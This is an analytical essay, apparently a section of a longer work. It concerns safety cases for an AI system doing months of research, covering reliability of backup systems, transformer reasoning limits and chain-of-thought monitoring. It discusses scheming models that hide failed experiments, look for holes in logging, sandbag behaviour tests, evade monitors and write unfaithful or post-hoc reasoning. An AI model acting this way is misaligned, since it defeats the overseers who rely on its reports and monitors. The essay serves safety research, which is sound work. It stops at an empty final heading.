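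The third calculation was wrong. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6, but the bomb produced 15. The designers understood the physics, but their model of the bomb left out a reaction. They had counted on only one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, to react. The lithium-7 reacted too, and Ord and colleagues report that it supplied most of the energy. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

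### Why one calculation failed

All three groups were experts who knew that a mistake could have serious consequences. They differed in how they treated what they did not know. LA-602 had no measurement for nitrogen, so it assumed the highest reaction rate thought physically possible. The designers of Castle Bravo in effect set the contribution of lithium-7 to zero. They wanted a best estimate of the yield, which required a complete list of the reactions. Any reaction missing from the list would make the bomb more powerful than they expected. A missing nitrogen reaction would probably not have mattered in LA-602, because the calculation already assumed that every collision released the maximum energy.

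The cosmic-ray argument doesn't require a list of possible disasters. If collisions at that energy could destroy a planet, even by a process nobody has thought of, cosmic rays could have done so at any point over billions of years. The argument does depend on a premise about how similar the natural and artificial collisions are, but physicists could investigate that premise without switching on the LHC.

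The outcomes themselves are weaker evidence than they look. Physicists had run an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety argument. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival, but nobody would be around to observe an Earth that had not survived. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and still found a very low risk. So an argument can be flawed without anything going wrong, and the fact that the atmosphere never caught fire does not show that LA-602 was free of mistakes. (Other stars are better evidence than the Earth, since people could have seen them destroyed and lived to report it.)

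The company can imitate LA-602 in some places. For example, it can assume that its AI will try to hide every failed experiment, and then ask whether the logging program would record them anyway. But the company has no evidence comparable to cosmic rays, because nobody has run 100,000 programmes like the one it is planning.

### When a second argument helps

The chance of a flaw limits how much confidence one argument can justify, so the company might look for a second. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The second argument would then reduce doubt a hundredfold.

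Now suppose that half of the doubt about each argument comes from an assumption they share, such as that the model will not change during the programme. There is a 0.5 per cent chance that this assumption is false and both arguments fail. The chance that both fail for unrelated reasons adds only about 0.0025 per cent. The second argument therefore halves the doubt, but a third or fourth with the same assumption would hardly reduce it further. Having different people write the arguments does not help if they all start from that assumption.

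Dependence between arguments is sometimes useful. The LHC report's case against black holes that do not decay assumed that they would keep an electric charge, which would make them stop inside the Earth. A black hole could lose its charge through a process that relies on physics very similar to that of Hawking radiation. If that physics is wrong, the argument that black holes decay fails, but the argument that they keep their charge becomes stronger. Ord and colleagues describe each layer of argument as removing some of the doubt left by the one before.

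### A tested system beside a simple one

Engineers meet the same problem when they build a backup. Suppose a nuclear reactor has two automatic systems, or channels, that can each shut it down, and each fails in one emergency in a thousand. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why the chance that both fail is usually greater than one in a million, the product of the two failure rates. Some emergencies are harder than others, so if one channel fails, the emergency is more likely to be a hard one, and the other channel is more likely to fail too. For example, if 1 per cent of emergencies are hard, and each channel fails in a tenth of those and never otherwise, each still fails in one emergency in a thousand. But both fail in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one emergency in 10,000. This is a hundred times the product of their failure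 rates, even though the channels fail independently within the hard cases.

Littlewood and Rushby recover most of the benefit of multiplying failure probabilities by making the second channel very simple. In their example, the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, the main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The backup was hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no design faults. They call such a channel "possibly perfect", meaning that it has some probability of never failing, however long it runs, and they estimate the probability that it is not perfect.

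The reactor can then fail to shut down only if the main channel fails in this emergency and the backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume pessimistically that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main channel does. The chance of a failed shutdown is at most P(A) × P(B), where P(A) is the chance that the main channel fails and P(B) is the chance that the backup is imperfect. The two can be multiplied because a hard emergency makes the main channel more likely to fail but does not change whether the backup's design is perfect.

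People's doubts about the two channels can still be connected. For example, the engineers may have misunderstood what both channels were supposed to do. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C for such common causes and assume that the system certainly fails if one is present:

P(failure) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A) × P(B)

Their example uses one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for P(A) and one in 100 for P(B), for a total of about two in 100,000. If the engineers reduced P(A) and P(B) to one in 10,000 each, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000 because of C. British nuclear regulators recommend that no one claim a probability below one in 100,000 for common causes.

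An incident in 2005 shows how one mistake can disable both a system and its backup. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. Both of the computers that managed the fuel had known faults, and the aircraft had put the "healthier" one in charge, but that computer could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft ignored its warnings unless both computers had failed. Because the aircraft wrongly classed the computer in charge as working, it left that computer in control and ignored the warnings.

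The company could copy the reactor's two-channel design. The AI would be the complex channel, which the company can test but not fully understand, and the logging program would be the simple one. Software proofs are one way to support a claim that such a program is perfect. If the AI tries to run an unlogged experiment on one task in 1,000, and there is a one-in-100 chance that the program has a flaw that lets such experiments through, multiplying the two gives a one-in-100,000 chance of an unlogged experiment on any given task.

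But Littlewood and Rushby's derivation assumes that a fault in the backup makes the main channel no more likely to fail. Scheming would break this assumption, because a scheming AI, unlike a reactor's control software, might look for a hole in the logging program, behave perfectly until it found one, and then use it. The chance of an unlogged experiment would then be as high as the chance of a hole, which is one in 100.

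### Support for theories that nobody can test

Physicists also debate whether to trust theories they cannot test. String theory, a proposed account of all the forces of nature, has had no experimental confirmation in more than three decades, yet many of its experts think it is probably on the right track. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, argues that such trust can be reasonable. He looks for facts about the world that the theory does not predict but that still make it more likely to agree with future experiments. He does not count elegance as a reason for trust, because it is hard to measure and he sees no reason grounded in observation to connect it with success.

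Dawid describes three kinds of support:

- *No alternatives.* Scientists have searched hard for another theory that solves the same problem and have not found one.
- *Success of similar theories.* Earlier theories in the field with the same kind of support usually passed their tests.
- *Unexpected explanatory reach.* The theory turns out to explain things that its inventors did not design it to explain.

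All three are supposed to work through the same intermediate claim, that few possible theories fit the existing data. If that is true, scientists who search for alternatives to a theory will tend to find none, and the theories they do develop will tend to be right because they have few rivals. And if there are more problems than possible theories, each theory will have to solve several problems, including some that nobody had in mind when developing it.

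None of the three arguments is worth much alone, and Dawid thinks string theory needs all three. Scientists may have found no alternatives because there are few, or because they did not look well enough. If they had a 90 per cent chance of missing any alternatives that existed, finding none would multiply the odds that there are none by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If they had searched thoroughly enough to reduce that chance to 20 per cent, it would multiply the odds by five. A record of success in the field helps because it suggests that scientists are good at finding the alternatives that exist. But the record counts only if the new theory resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for something as difficult as string theory. If the theory also explains things it was not built to explain, that can reassure physicists that they understand the new area well enough to make the comparison.

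Dawid's best example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles get their mass. Physicists trusted it almost unanimously before experiments found the Higgs boson in 2012. But their field already had many tested theories, and Dawid says that non-empirical support is significant only if ordinary experiments have succeeded elsewhere in the field.

Critics have attacked each kind of support. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) argues that the first kind has an obvious weak point, which is that there may be alternatives nobody has thought of yet. In *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), the physicist Daniele Oriti adds that careful scientists rarely claim to have no alternatives, and more often say that a theory is the best of those available or the only option left. He also notes, as Dawid acknowledges, that a theory can have unexpected reach for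 reasons other than being right. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) examines "naturalness", the expectation that a good theory does not need delicately adjusted constants. It grants that the idea has a record of success but denies that this record justifies continuing to trust it, as physicists want to do.

An alignment argument could use all three kinds to some extent, but the first is unavailable where the company most needs it. The company cannot claim that honesty is the only explanation for its AI reporting failures, because evaluation awareness or better concealment could produce the same clean record. It can make a more modest claim about the logging program if skilled people have spent years trying to bypass it and failed. Cryptographers trust some ciphers partly for this reason.

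Judging an argument by the success of similar arguments requires a record that the field mostly does not have. The company could start one by writing down, before each experiment, whether it expects a method to transfer to a harder task and why, and then counting how often it was right. If it was right 18 times out of 20, it would have a reason to trust the same kind of argument about the next task of similar difficulty. Applying the record to the months-long programme would require a further premise, that this kind of argument is also reliable for work of that length.

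Unexpected reach looks more promising, because developers can run so many experiments. Suppose researchers invent a theory of training to explain why models flatter users, and it also explains when models conceal failed experiments. This is a better reason to trust the theory than another success with flattery. But the researchers would still have found both effects in the test domain, so the theory might leave out something that matters only in the target domain, as the model of Castle Bravo left out lithium-7.

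Dawid says that non-empirical support has never been conclusive in any field of science. Physicists can accept that, since someone who trusts the wrong theory of gravity mainly loses years of work, but the company has more at stake.

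## Why might a model have to write down its hardest reasoning?

The company wants a reason to trust its AI that will still apply in month five of the programme, even if the AI can recognise tests. The design of language models may provide one. If a model cannot reason at length without writing, and people can read what it writes, then a complicated plan to sabotage the research would have to appear somewhere in its chain of thought.

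Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer. A transformer handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time. For each new token, it runs the text through a stack of perhaps a hundred layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, using the previous layer's numbers for that token and the tokens before it. One run through the stack is called a *forward pass*. The model then adds the new token to the text and starts again from the bottom layer.

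Results move only upwards through a model's stack of layers, so layer 59 can never use what layer 60 worked out, even on later passes. The one exception is the token the model writes, which goes back in at the bottom. A calculation that avoids the written text therefore cannot run through more layers in sequence than the stack contains. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough series of reasoning steps must pass through the chain of thought.

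This constraint is structural, so it holds whatever the model's goals are. Padding the text with harmless words would not avoid it, because extra tokens let the model do more calculations in parallel but do not let any hidden calculation run for more steps in sequence.

### What one pass can compute

Researchers make this precise by comparing a transformer to a *circuit*, a network of simple gates that each take some bits and output one. The *depth* of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that do not need each other's outputs can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence.

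The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with *threshold gates*. A threshold gate counts the 1s among its inputs and compares the count with a fixed number. For example, a gate that tests for "at most three" outputs 0 for the input 110011, which has four 1s. As the input length n increases, the number of gates may grow as fast as some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, but the circuit's depth must stay the same.

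Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a single forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. A layer mostly multiplies and adds, and threshold circuits can add up a long list of numbers in constant depth. The number of layers does not depend on the length of the text, so stacking the circuits for all the layers still gives constant depth. The proof assumes that each number inside the model has on the order of log n bits, enough to identify any position in the text but not to store the whole text. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought put them in TC⁰.

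Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of n, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, a single pass cannot always work out whether a long list of rules such as "if A and B, then C" leads to a contradiction, because that problem is as hard as any in P. If they are wrong, the theorem might not rule out anything that matters for safety.

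### Shuffling five cards

Suppose five cards lie in the order A B C D E, and a model has to report their order after a series of shuffles. The first shuffle swaps the first two cards, the second moves the last card to the front, and the third swaps the second card with the fifth. A model that writes down its intermediate results would produce:

- B A C D E
- E B A C D
- E D A C B

Each row depends only on the row above and the next instruction, so the thousandth shuffle is no harder than the third.

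A model that has to answer at once could combine the shuffles in pairs, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, which turns a thousand shuffles into five hundred. Repeating this gives the answer after ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A million shuffles take twenty rounds. The number of rounds grows slowly as shuffles are added, but the model's number of layers is fixed.

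Some problems have a shortcut. If each instruction only turned a dial forward by some number of places, the order would not matter, and the model could add up all the turns at once. The order does matter when shuffling cards, and in 1986 David Barrington proved that combining shuffles of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log n. A constant-depth shortcut for the cards would therefore make TC⁰ equal to NC¹, and complexity theorists widely believe the two are different.

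In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. When the models had to answer directly, their accuracy was mostly about 20 per cent, the same as guessing a number from one to five. Models that learned to write the intermediate results did well, though the researchers scored them on predicting each step from correct earlier steps, not on producing the whole chain. To check whether the intermediate results helped only by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers trained other models to predict the same results without being able to write them down and use them. Those models failed.

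But the pairing method also shows how loose the limit can be. If each round took two layers, a model with 100 layers could manage 50 rounds, which is enough for about 10¹⁵ shuffles, far more than any text could hold. So the theorem does not rule out a large model tracking the cards without writing anything down, although a model might never learn the method in training. For the if-then rules, nobody knows a shortcut as good as pairing. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their limits apply only to large enough inputs, and that a transformer may solve small cases of these problems easily.

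### What the written steps add

How much a chain of thought helps depends on its length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), CoT(t) stands for the problems that a transformer can solve by writing on the order of t tokens, and TIME(t) for those that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in on the order of t steps. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the main result is:

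TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

The first half holds because a transformer can imitate the machine step by step. It writes one token for each step and looks back over its earlier tokens to recover what the machine had stored. The second half holds because a computer can imitate the transformer. There are n + t tokens, and processing each one means looking back over up to n + t others, so the work grows roughly as (n + t)², which is at most 2(t² + n²).

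If t can be any fixed power of n, both ends of the formula give P. The results for different lengths are:

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can, including the card problem |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly P |

Li and colleagues explain why a very short chain of thought adds so little to what a model can compute. If each token is a 0 or a 1, ten tokens can form only 1,024 different texts. A circuit can try them all in parallel and pick the one the model would have written. Each further token doubles the number of texts, so trying them all soon becomes impossible. A model may therefore be able to do without a short chain of thought even when it usually writes one.

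The first half of the formula assumes a small change to the standard transformer design and an idealised form of attention, the operation by which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. These caveats matter little for the company's safety argument, which depends on the limit for a single pass. That limit holds for all possible weights, including any that a scheming model might have.

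Researchers can prove results without the unproved conjectures, but those results are much weaker. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) considers a model that has to look up an entry in a table of n entries, use the result to look up another, and so on. It proves that a model with a single layer must write at least on the order of √(n/Hdp) tokens, where H is the number of attention units in the layer, d is how many numbers the layer keeps for each token, and p is the number of bits in each number. With 64 attention units, 8,192 numbers per token and 16 bits per number, Hdp is about 8.4 million. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound doesn't require even one written token until the table has about 8.4 million entries. The bound is also for a single layer, and real models have many.

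### Measuring the limit for a real model

These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without end, but the company has one model of a fixed size. For this case, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a measure called *opaque serial depth* in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, that a model can carry out without passing through something people can read. Researchers usually can't find the exact value, but they can calculate an upper limit from the model's design. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the limits range from 4,490 to 11,662.

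Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers each layer keeps per token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms, which are rounded up, appear because a computer can add a long list of numbers in pairs, just as the model could combine the shuffles. With 100 layers, d = 16,384 and about a million tokens of text, the depth is 100 × (56 + 20 + 17), or 9,300. Doubling d would raise it by only 400. But if the model writes 10,000 tokens, a calculation that runs through all of them can be up to 93 million operations long.

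Depth has also grown slowly in practice. Sheffield and colleagues found no openly available chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000, and they quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Developers have obtained longer reasoning mostly by having models write more. The company can calculate the depth of a planned successor before training it, and could refuse to build one above a fixed limit. This limit would exclude designs that feed hidden numbers back to the bottom of the stack many times.

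The company would still not know which plans fit within 9,300 operations, because nobody has worked out how many additions and multiplications it takes to plan the sabotage of a research programme. A model that had learned a suitable trick in training might not need many.

The number also depends on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts a whole passage and then revises it several times. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of a comparable ordinary model if people cannot understand the drafts, and at 1.1 times if they can. Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if the model first learned to write it by imitating material that people understand, even if later training garbles it. This lets them calculate the depth in advance, but a low depth does not guarantee that anyone can follow the text.

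### Having to write and tending to write

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by 41 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, combines the structural argument with a claim about language. It argues that for hard enough tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand what it writes there. The first claim follows from the transformer's design. The second is a bridging premise, supported by the fact that models learn to write from human text and so far mostly use words as people do.

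The mathematics does not support the second part. Li and colleagues proved that written steps let a transformer imitate any circuit. In their proof, the model writes down the output of one gate after another, so its chain of thought is a string of 0s and 1s that would mean nothing to a reader without the circuit diagram.

Korbak and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why a model might reveal a bad intention. It may *need* to write out its reasoning to do the task, or it may only *tend* to. Models that exploit flaws in their training tasks have written things like "Let's hack" in their chains of thought, which helped developers catch them. But nobody knows how much of this came from need and how much from habit. A model might drop the habit if it learned that people were monitoring it, or if training rewarded shorter reasoning. If the company catches its system this way on easy tasks,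 it has learned about the system's habits, which may not carry over to the target domain.

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor a model's reasoning fragile because even the need to write readable text could disappear. Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to keep its working legible. If developers instead reward working that looks good, the model may learn to leave out whatever looks bad. Rewarding pleasant final answers can have a similar effect, since the same network produces the working and the answer. A new design might also let models reason at length without text. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well they can monitor each model and consider the result before training or releasing it.

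Some harmful acts need little reasoning. Leaving a failed experiment out of a report, for example, takes no more thought than including it. A months-long campaign of sabotage that anticipates what reviewers will check is much harder to improvise. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks require this kind of planning, but they leave the question open. They also expect that more harmful acts will need no planning as people come to routinely trust AI with important work.

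### Computation and rationalisation

A model that cannot answer a question without writing must do at least some of the computation in its chain of thought. Otherwise, the chain of thought may be a *rationalisation*, an explanation of an answer the model had already reached internally. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that the known failures of monitoring came from cases where the model did not need to write, and that monitoring works when the model does need to. In their own experiments on tasks that required a chain of thought, monitoring worked almost perfectly.

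Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found exceptions. They gave models difficult diagnosis problems and kept only the cases in which a model answering at once would have given the correct diagnosis less than 1 per cent of the time, so the text could not be a rationalisation. They then compared how often the model was right with and without a given fact about the patient. If a model is right 50 per cent of the time with the fact and 40 per cent without it, the fact must have mattered in at least a fifth of its correct answers. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of correct answers, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24 per cent. The models almost never mentioned either influence.

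A model can need text for one part of a task and not for another. For example, it may have to write to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but then take the patient's age into account in a single pass, without writing. Bürger and colleagues therefore distinguish text the model needs for the answer from text it needs for whatever the monitor is looking for. They expect monitoring to become reliable when the model has to devote many consecutive passes to what the monitor is looking for, though they have not tested this.

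Letting a patient's sex slightly influence a diagnosis is much simpler than making a plan, and the experiments used fairly small models. But the company's system could do harm through similarly small biases. It might need pages of text to compare five possible experiments, but only a single forward pass to favor the one least likely to expose a flaw in its successor. It would have to reason at length about that choice only if the choice were difficult, for example because the five experiments had to fit into a larger scheme.

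### What models can do without writing

How much reasoning a model can do in one pass, without writing anything down, has to be measured, and it changes as models improve. Even a short chain of facts can be too much. To answer "In which country was Alan Turing born?" in one pass, a model may have to recall the city and then look up its country. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models manage such questions when the second lookup resembles those in their training, and fail when it does not, even if they can recall both facts separately. This may be because results flow only from earlier layers to later ones. If the model stores the city's country in an early layer but finds the city only in a later one, it can't go back to look up the country. Writing down the city's name would solve this, because the model would then process the name starting from the first layer.

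*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's published results, describes Astra as much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at doing tasks without any chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra runs the text through part of its stack more than once, which could contribute to the improvement, but Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra-class models could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that included instructions to try. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The structural argument predicts this pattern. But the inference is only as reliable as the search for hidden reasoning, and Astra can do more tasks with little reasoning than Sol could.

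The company could measure its margin by making its system answer without a chain of thought and recording how long the tasks it completes would take a skilled person. If the system fails at every task that would take more than ten minutes, it would almost certainly have to write out its reasoning to plan a scheme that would take a person weeks. The margin is much smaller if the system can complete tasks that would take a day. But this measurement is itself a test of behaviour, and a scheming model that recognised it could fail on purpose.

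## Does the written reasoning show what the model is really doing?

Even if a model has to write down its longest reasoning, people may not be able to tell from the text what it is doing. Researchers have tested whether the text does show this since 2023, and the results vary by model.

### Planting a hint

To find out whether a chain of thought leaves something out, a researcher has to know what influenced the answer, and normally nobody does. Researchers usually solve this by adding an influence themselves. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, then switches to C when the researcher asks again and adds a remark that a professor favours C. If this happens often enough to rule out chance, the remark caused the switch, and the researcher can check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

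Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They built sets of similar cases that differed in one biasing feature, as the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes ("CoT" means chain of thought). The feature changed the models' answers, but their chains of thought did not mention it.

In April 2025 Anthropic gave hints to two newer models trained to reason at length. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian press report on this research, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In most of these cases, then, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint.

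These percentages depend heavily on the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that R1 described the influence of the paper's cues 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Because the rate varies this much for a single model, it is, in Norton's terms, more like the melting point of wax than that of bismuth. The low figure for helpful hints should worry the company most, because a shortcut that makes the system's work easier is a helpful hint.

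### What an omission means

Some researchers think the hint test is too strict. A model's answer results from billions of small calculations, so no short text could list everything that affected it. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a text that leaves out the hint is incomplete but not necessarily false. A hint can also shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Models with a larger budget for reasoning also mentioned the hint much more often.

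Researchers can test faithfulness without a hint by cutting a chain of thought short, or inserting a mistake, and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, that is good evidence that the model was using what it wrote. But the company wants to know why its system chose one experiment over another, and the system's calculations can depend on text that doesn't contain the reason.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shifted the question to whether the text contains enough for developers to monitor a model in practice. METR treats the chain of thought as a tool, like an accountant's scratch paper. An inspector can learn a lot about a complicated fraud from that paper, even though it doesn't record why the accountant took the job. PulseAugur's summary of the experiments, *AI chain-of-thought reasoning is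 informative for safety analysis despite unfaithfulness*, reports that models were almost always faithful when the reasoning was complex enough to require a chain of thought. METR also built a detector that usually identified when a model had used a clue, even if the text was unfaithful.

A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, an online discussion of Anthropic's results, offers the likely explanation that following a hint takes so little reasoning that a model can do it in one forward pass. The structural argument does not cover such short reasoning, so the hint experiments are weak evidence about long plans, which the model would have to write down. Even in long plans, small influences can go unmentioned, as Bürger and colleagues found.

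### Measuring what a monitor can tell

A *monitor* is a person or, more often, another language model that reads the text and judges what the first model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) introduced a set of tests for how well this works. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, explain why they measure monitorability instead of faithfulness. If a model doing long multiplication leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4, its text is not fully faithful, but anyone who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. A monitor can fail because the text lacks the information it needs, or because the information is in a form it can't understand.

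In some of the tests, researchers plant an influence, as in the hint experiments, and ask the monitor whether it affected the model's answer. In others, they give the model a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and ask the monitor which steps the model took. In the rest, they ask about a property of the result that they can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on an impossible programming task.

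The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything gets 1 × 0 = 0, one that flips a coin gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that correctly classifies 90 per cent of each kind gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Planted hints need the same correction as the facts in Bürger and colleagues' diagnosis experiments, because the model would sometimes have given the hinted answer anyway. If it does so 20 per cent of the time without the hint and 50 per cent with it, the hint accounts for at least 60 per cent of the hinted answers. A monitor that detects the hint's influence in 45 per cent of the hinted answers has therefore found up to three-quarters of what there was to find. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score of this form:

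monitorability = min(share of hinted answers flagged ÷ share the hint must have caused, 1)

This calculation goes wrong if a hint has no real effect. The model's answers vary, so about half of such hints will appear to raise the rate slightly, and the monitor will lose marks for not finding an influence that did not exist. To avoid this, Guan and colleagues ask each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without, use 60 per cent of the answers to decide whether the hint works, and calculate the score from the rest.

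The correction changed OpenAI's conclusion about the amount of training. In the original results, monitorability on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, seemed to drop late in a long run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. But after about step 600, too few of the hints still had any effect for the score to be meaningful. The drop was noise, so the test doesn't show whether training had made the text less informative.

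The effect of length is clearer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, confirms an earlier finding that models are generally easier to monitor when they write more. On these tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought also did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Developers may be able to gain this advantage by choosing a smaller model that reasons at greater length. Inc. Russia describes an earlier OpenAI result in which such a model sometimes matched a stronger one with a short chain of thought. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power. A company with months of work to supervise might accept that trade-off, but perhaps not if a competitor refused it.

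### Training that acts on the text

Korbak and colleagues warned that rewarding or penalising a model's written reasoning can teach the model to leave out whatever looks bad. OpenAI therefore tries to keep this reasoning away from the automated graders that set rewards. Guan and colleagues describe the aim as avoiding "strong optimization pressure" on chains of thought. According to CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, which reposts an OpenAI announcement, OpenAI avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning.

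In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let graders see the chain of thought in some training of recent models, as Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains. A forum post, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, lists GPT-5.4 Thinking among the affected models and says that GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that it had reduced monitorability, and the Redwood reviewers mostly agreed with its analysis. That finding is reassuring about a limited accident, but it would be a poor reason to grade the chain of thought on purpose.

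Hiding the written reasoning from graders may not be enough. In another experiment that Exame describes, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed a hint. Although the reward was for the answer, the models often wrote false arguments for it instead of mentioning the hint. One commentator, in *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful*, suggests that the models inferred from the set-up that they should justify the answer after the fact. A developer who accidentally rewards cheating may therefore get a model that also writes false reasoning to defend the result.

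Some researchers want to train models to write more useful reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward chains of thought that carry information about the model's output, measured mathematically by how much the text reduces a reader's uncertainty about what the model will do next. The method needs no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) develops three methods specifically for planted influences.

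It is less clear that such training would expose a motive. If the company's system omits a failed experiment from its report, the sentence "I will now describe the four successful experiments" in its reasoning would predict the report very well without hinting at wrongdoing. The three deliberately degraded models are also stand-ins for future models, so someone would have to argue that whatever makes a future model's text uninformative resembles what the researchers did to these three.

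### Drift and internal vectors

Written reasoning can also become hard to read without anybody rewarding or penalising it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and reported in the system card that the model reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. People can generally understand the reasoning, but it contains more phrases whose meaning is unclear, though AISI expects that some of these would make sense in context. AISI also has preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible in the later stages of a long task, which is where the company would depend on it.

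Outside testers may not see the model's chain of thought. AI companies often provide a summary instead, and in AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80 per cent of these summaries were missing on long simulated runs.

Written reasoning would show even less of what a model is doing if the model reasoned in *internal vectors*, the lists of numbers that pass between layers. An ordinary transformer has to reduce each intermediate result to one token before it can start again at its first layer. A token chosen from 100,000 options carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 8,192 16-bit numbers can hold 131,072 bits. A model that feeds the vector back to its first layers therefore keeps far more of its intermediate work, in a form nobody can read as language. *Looped* models, which run the same layers several times before they write a token, are a step in this direction. How much monitorability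 they lose depends on how much work they do between tokens.

Drift at least gives some warning, because the words become strange. A model that does more of its reasoning internally could keep writing clear English after it no longer needed to. The company would notice only by measuring what the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

### What happened in 2026

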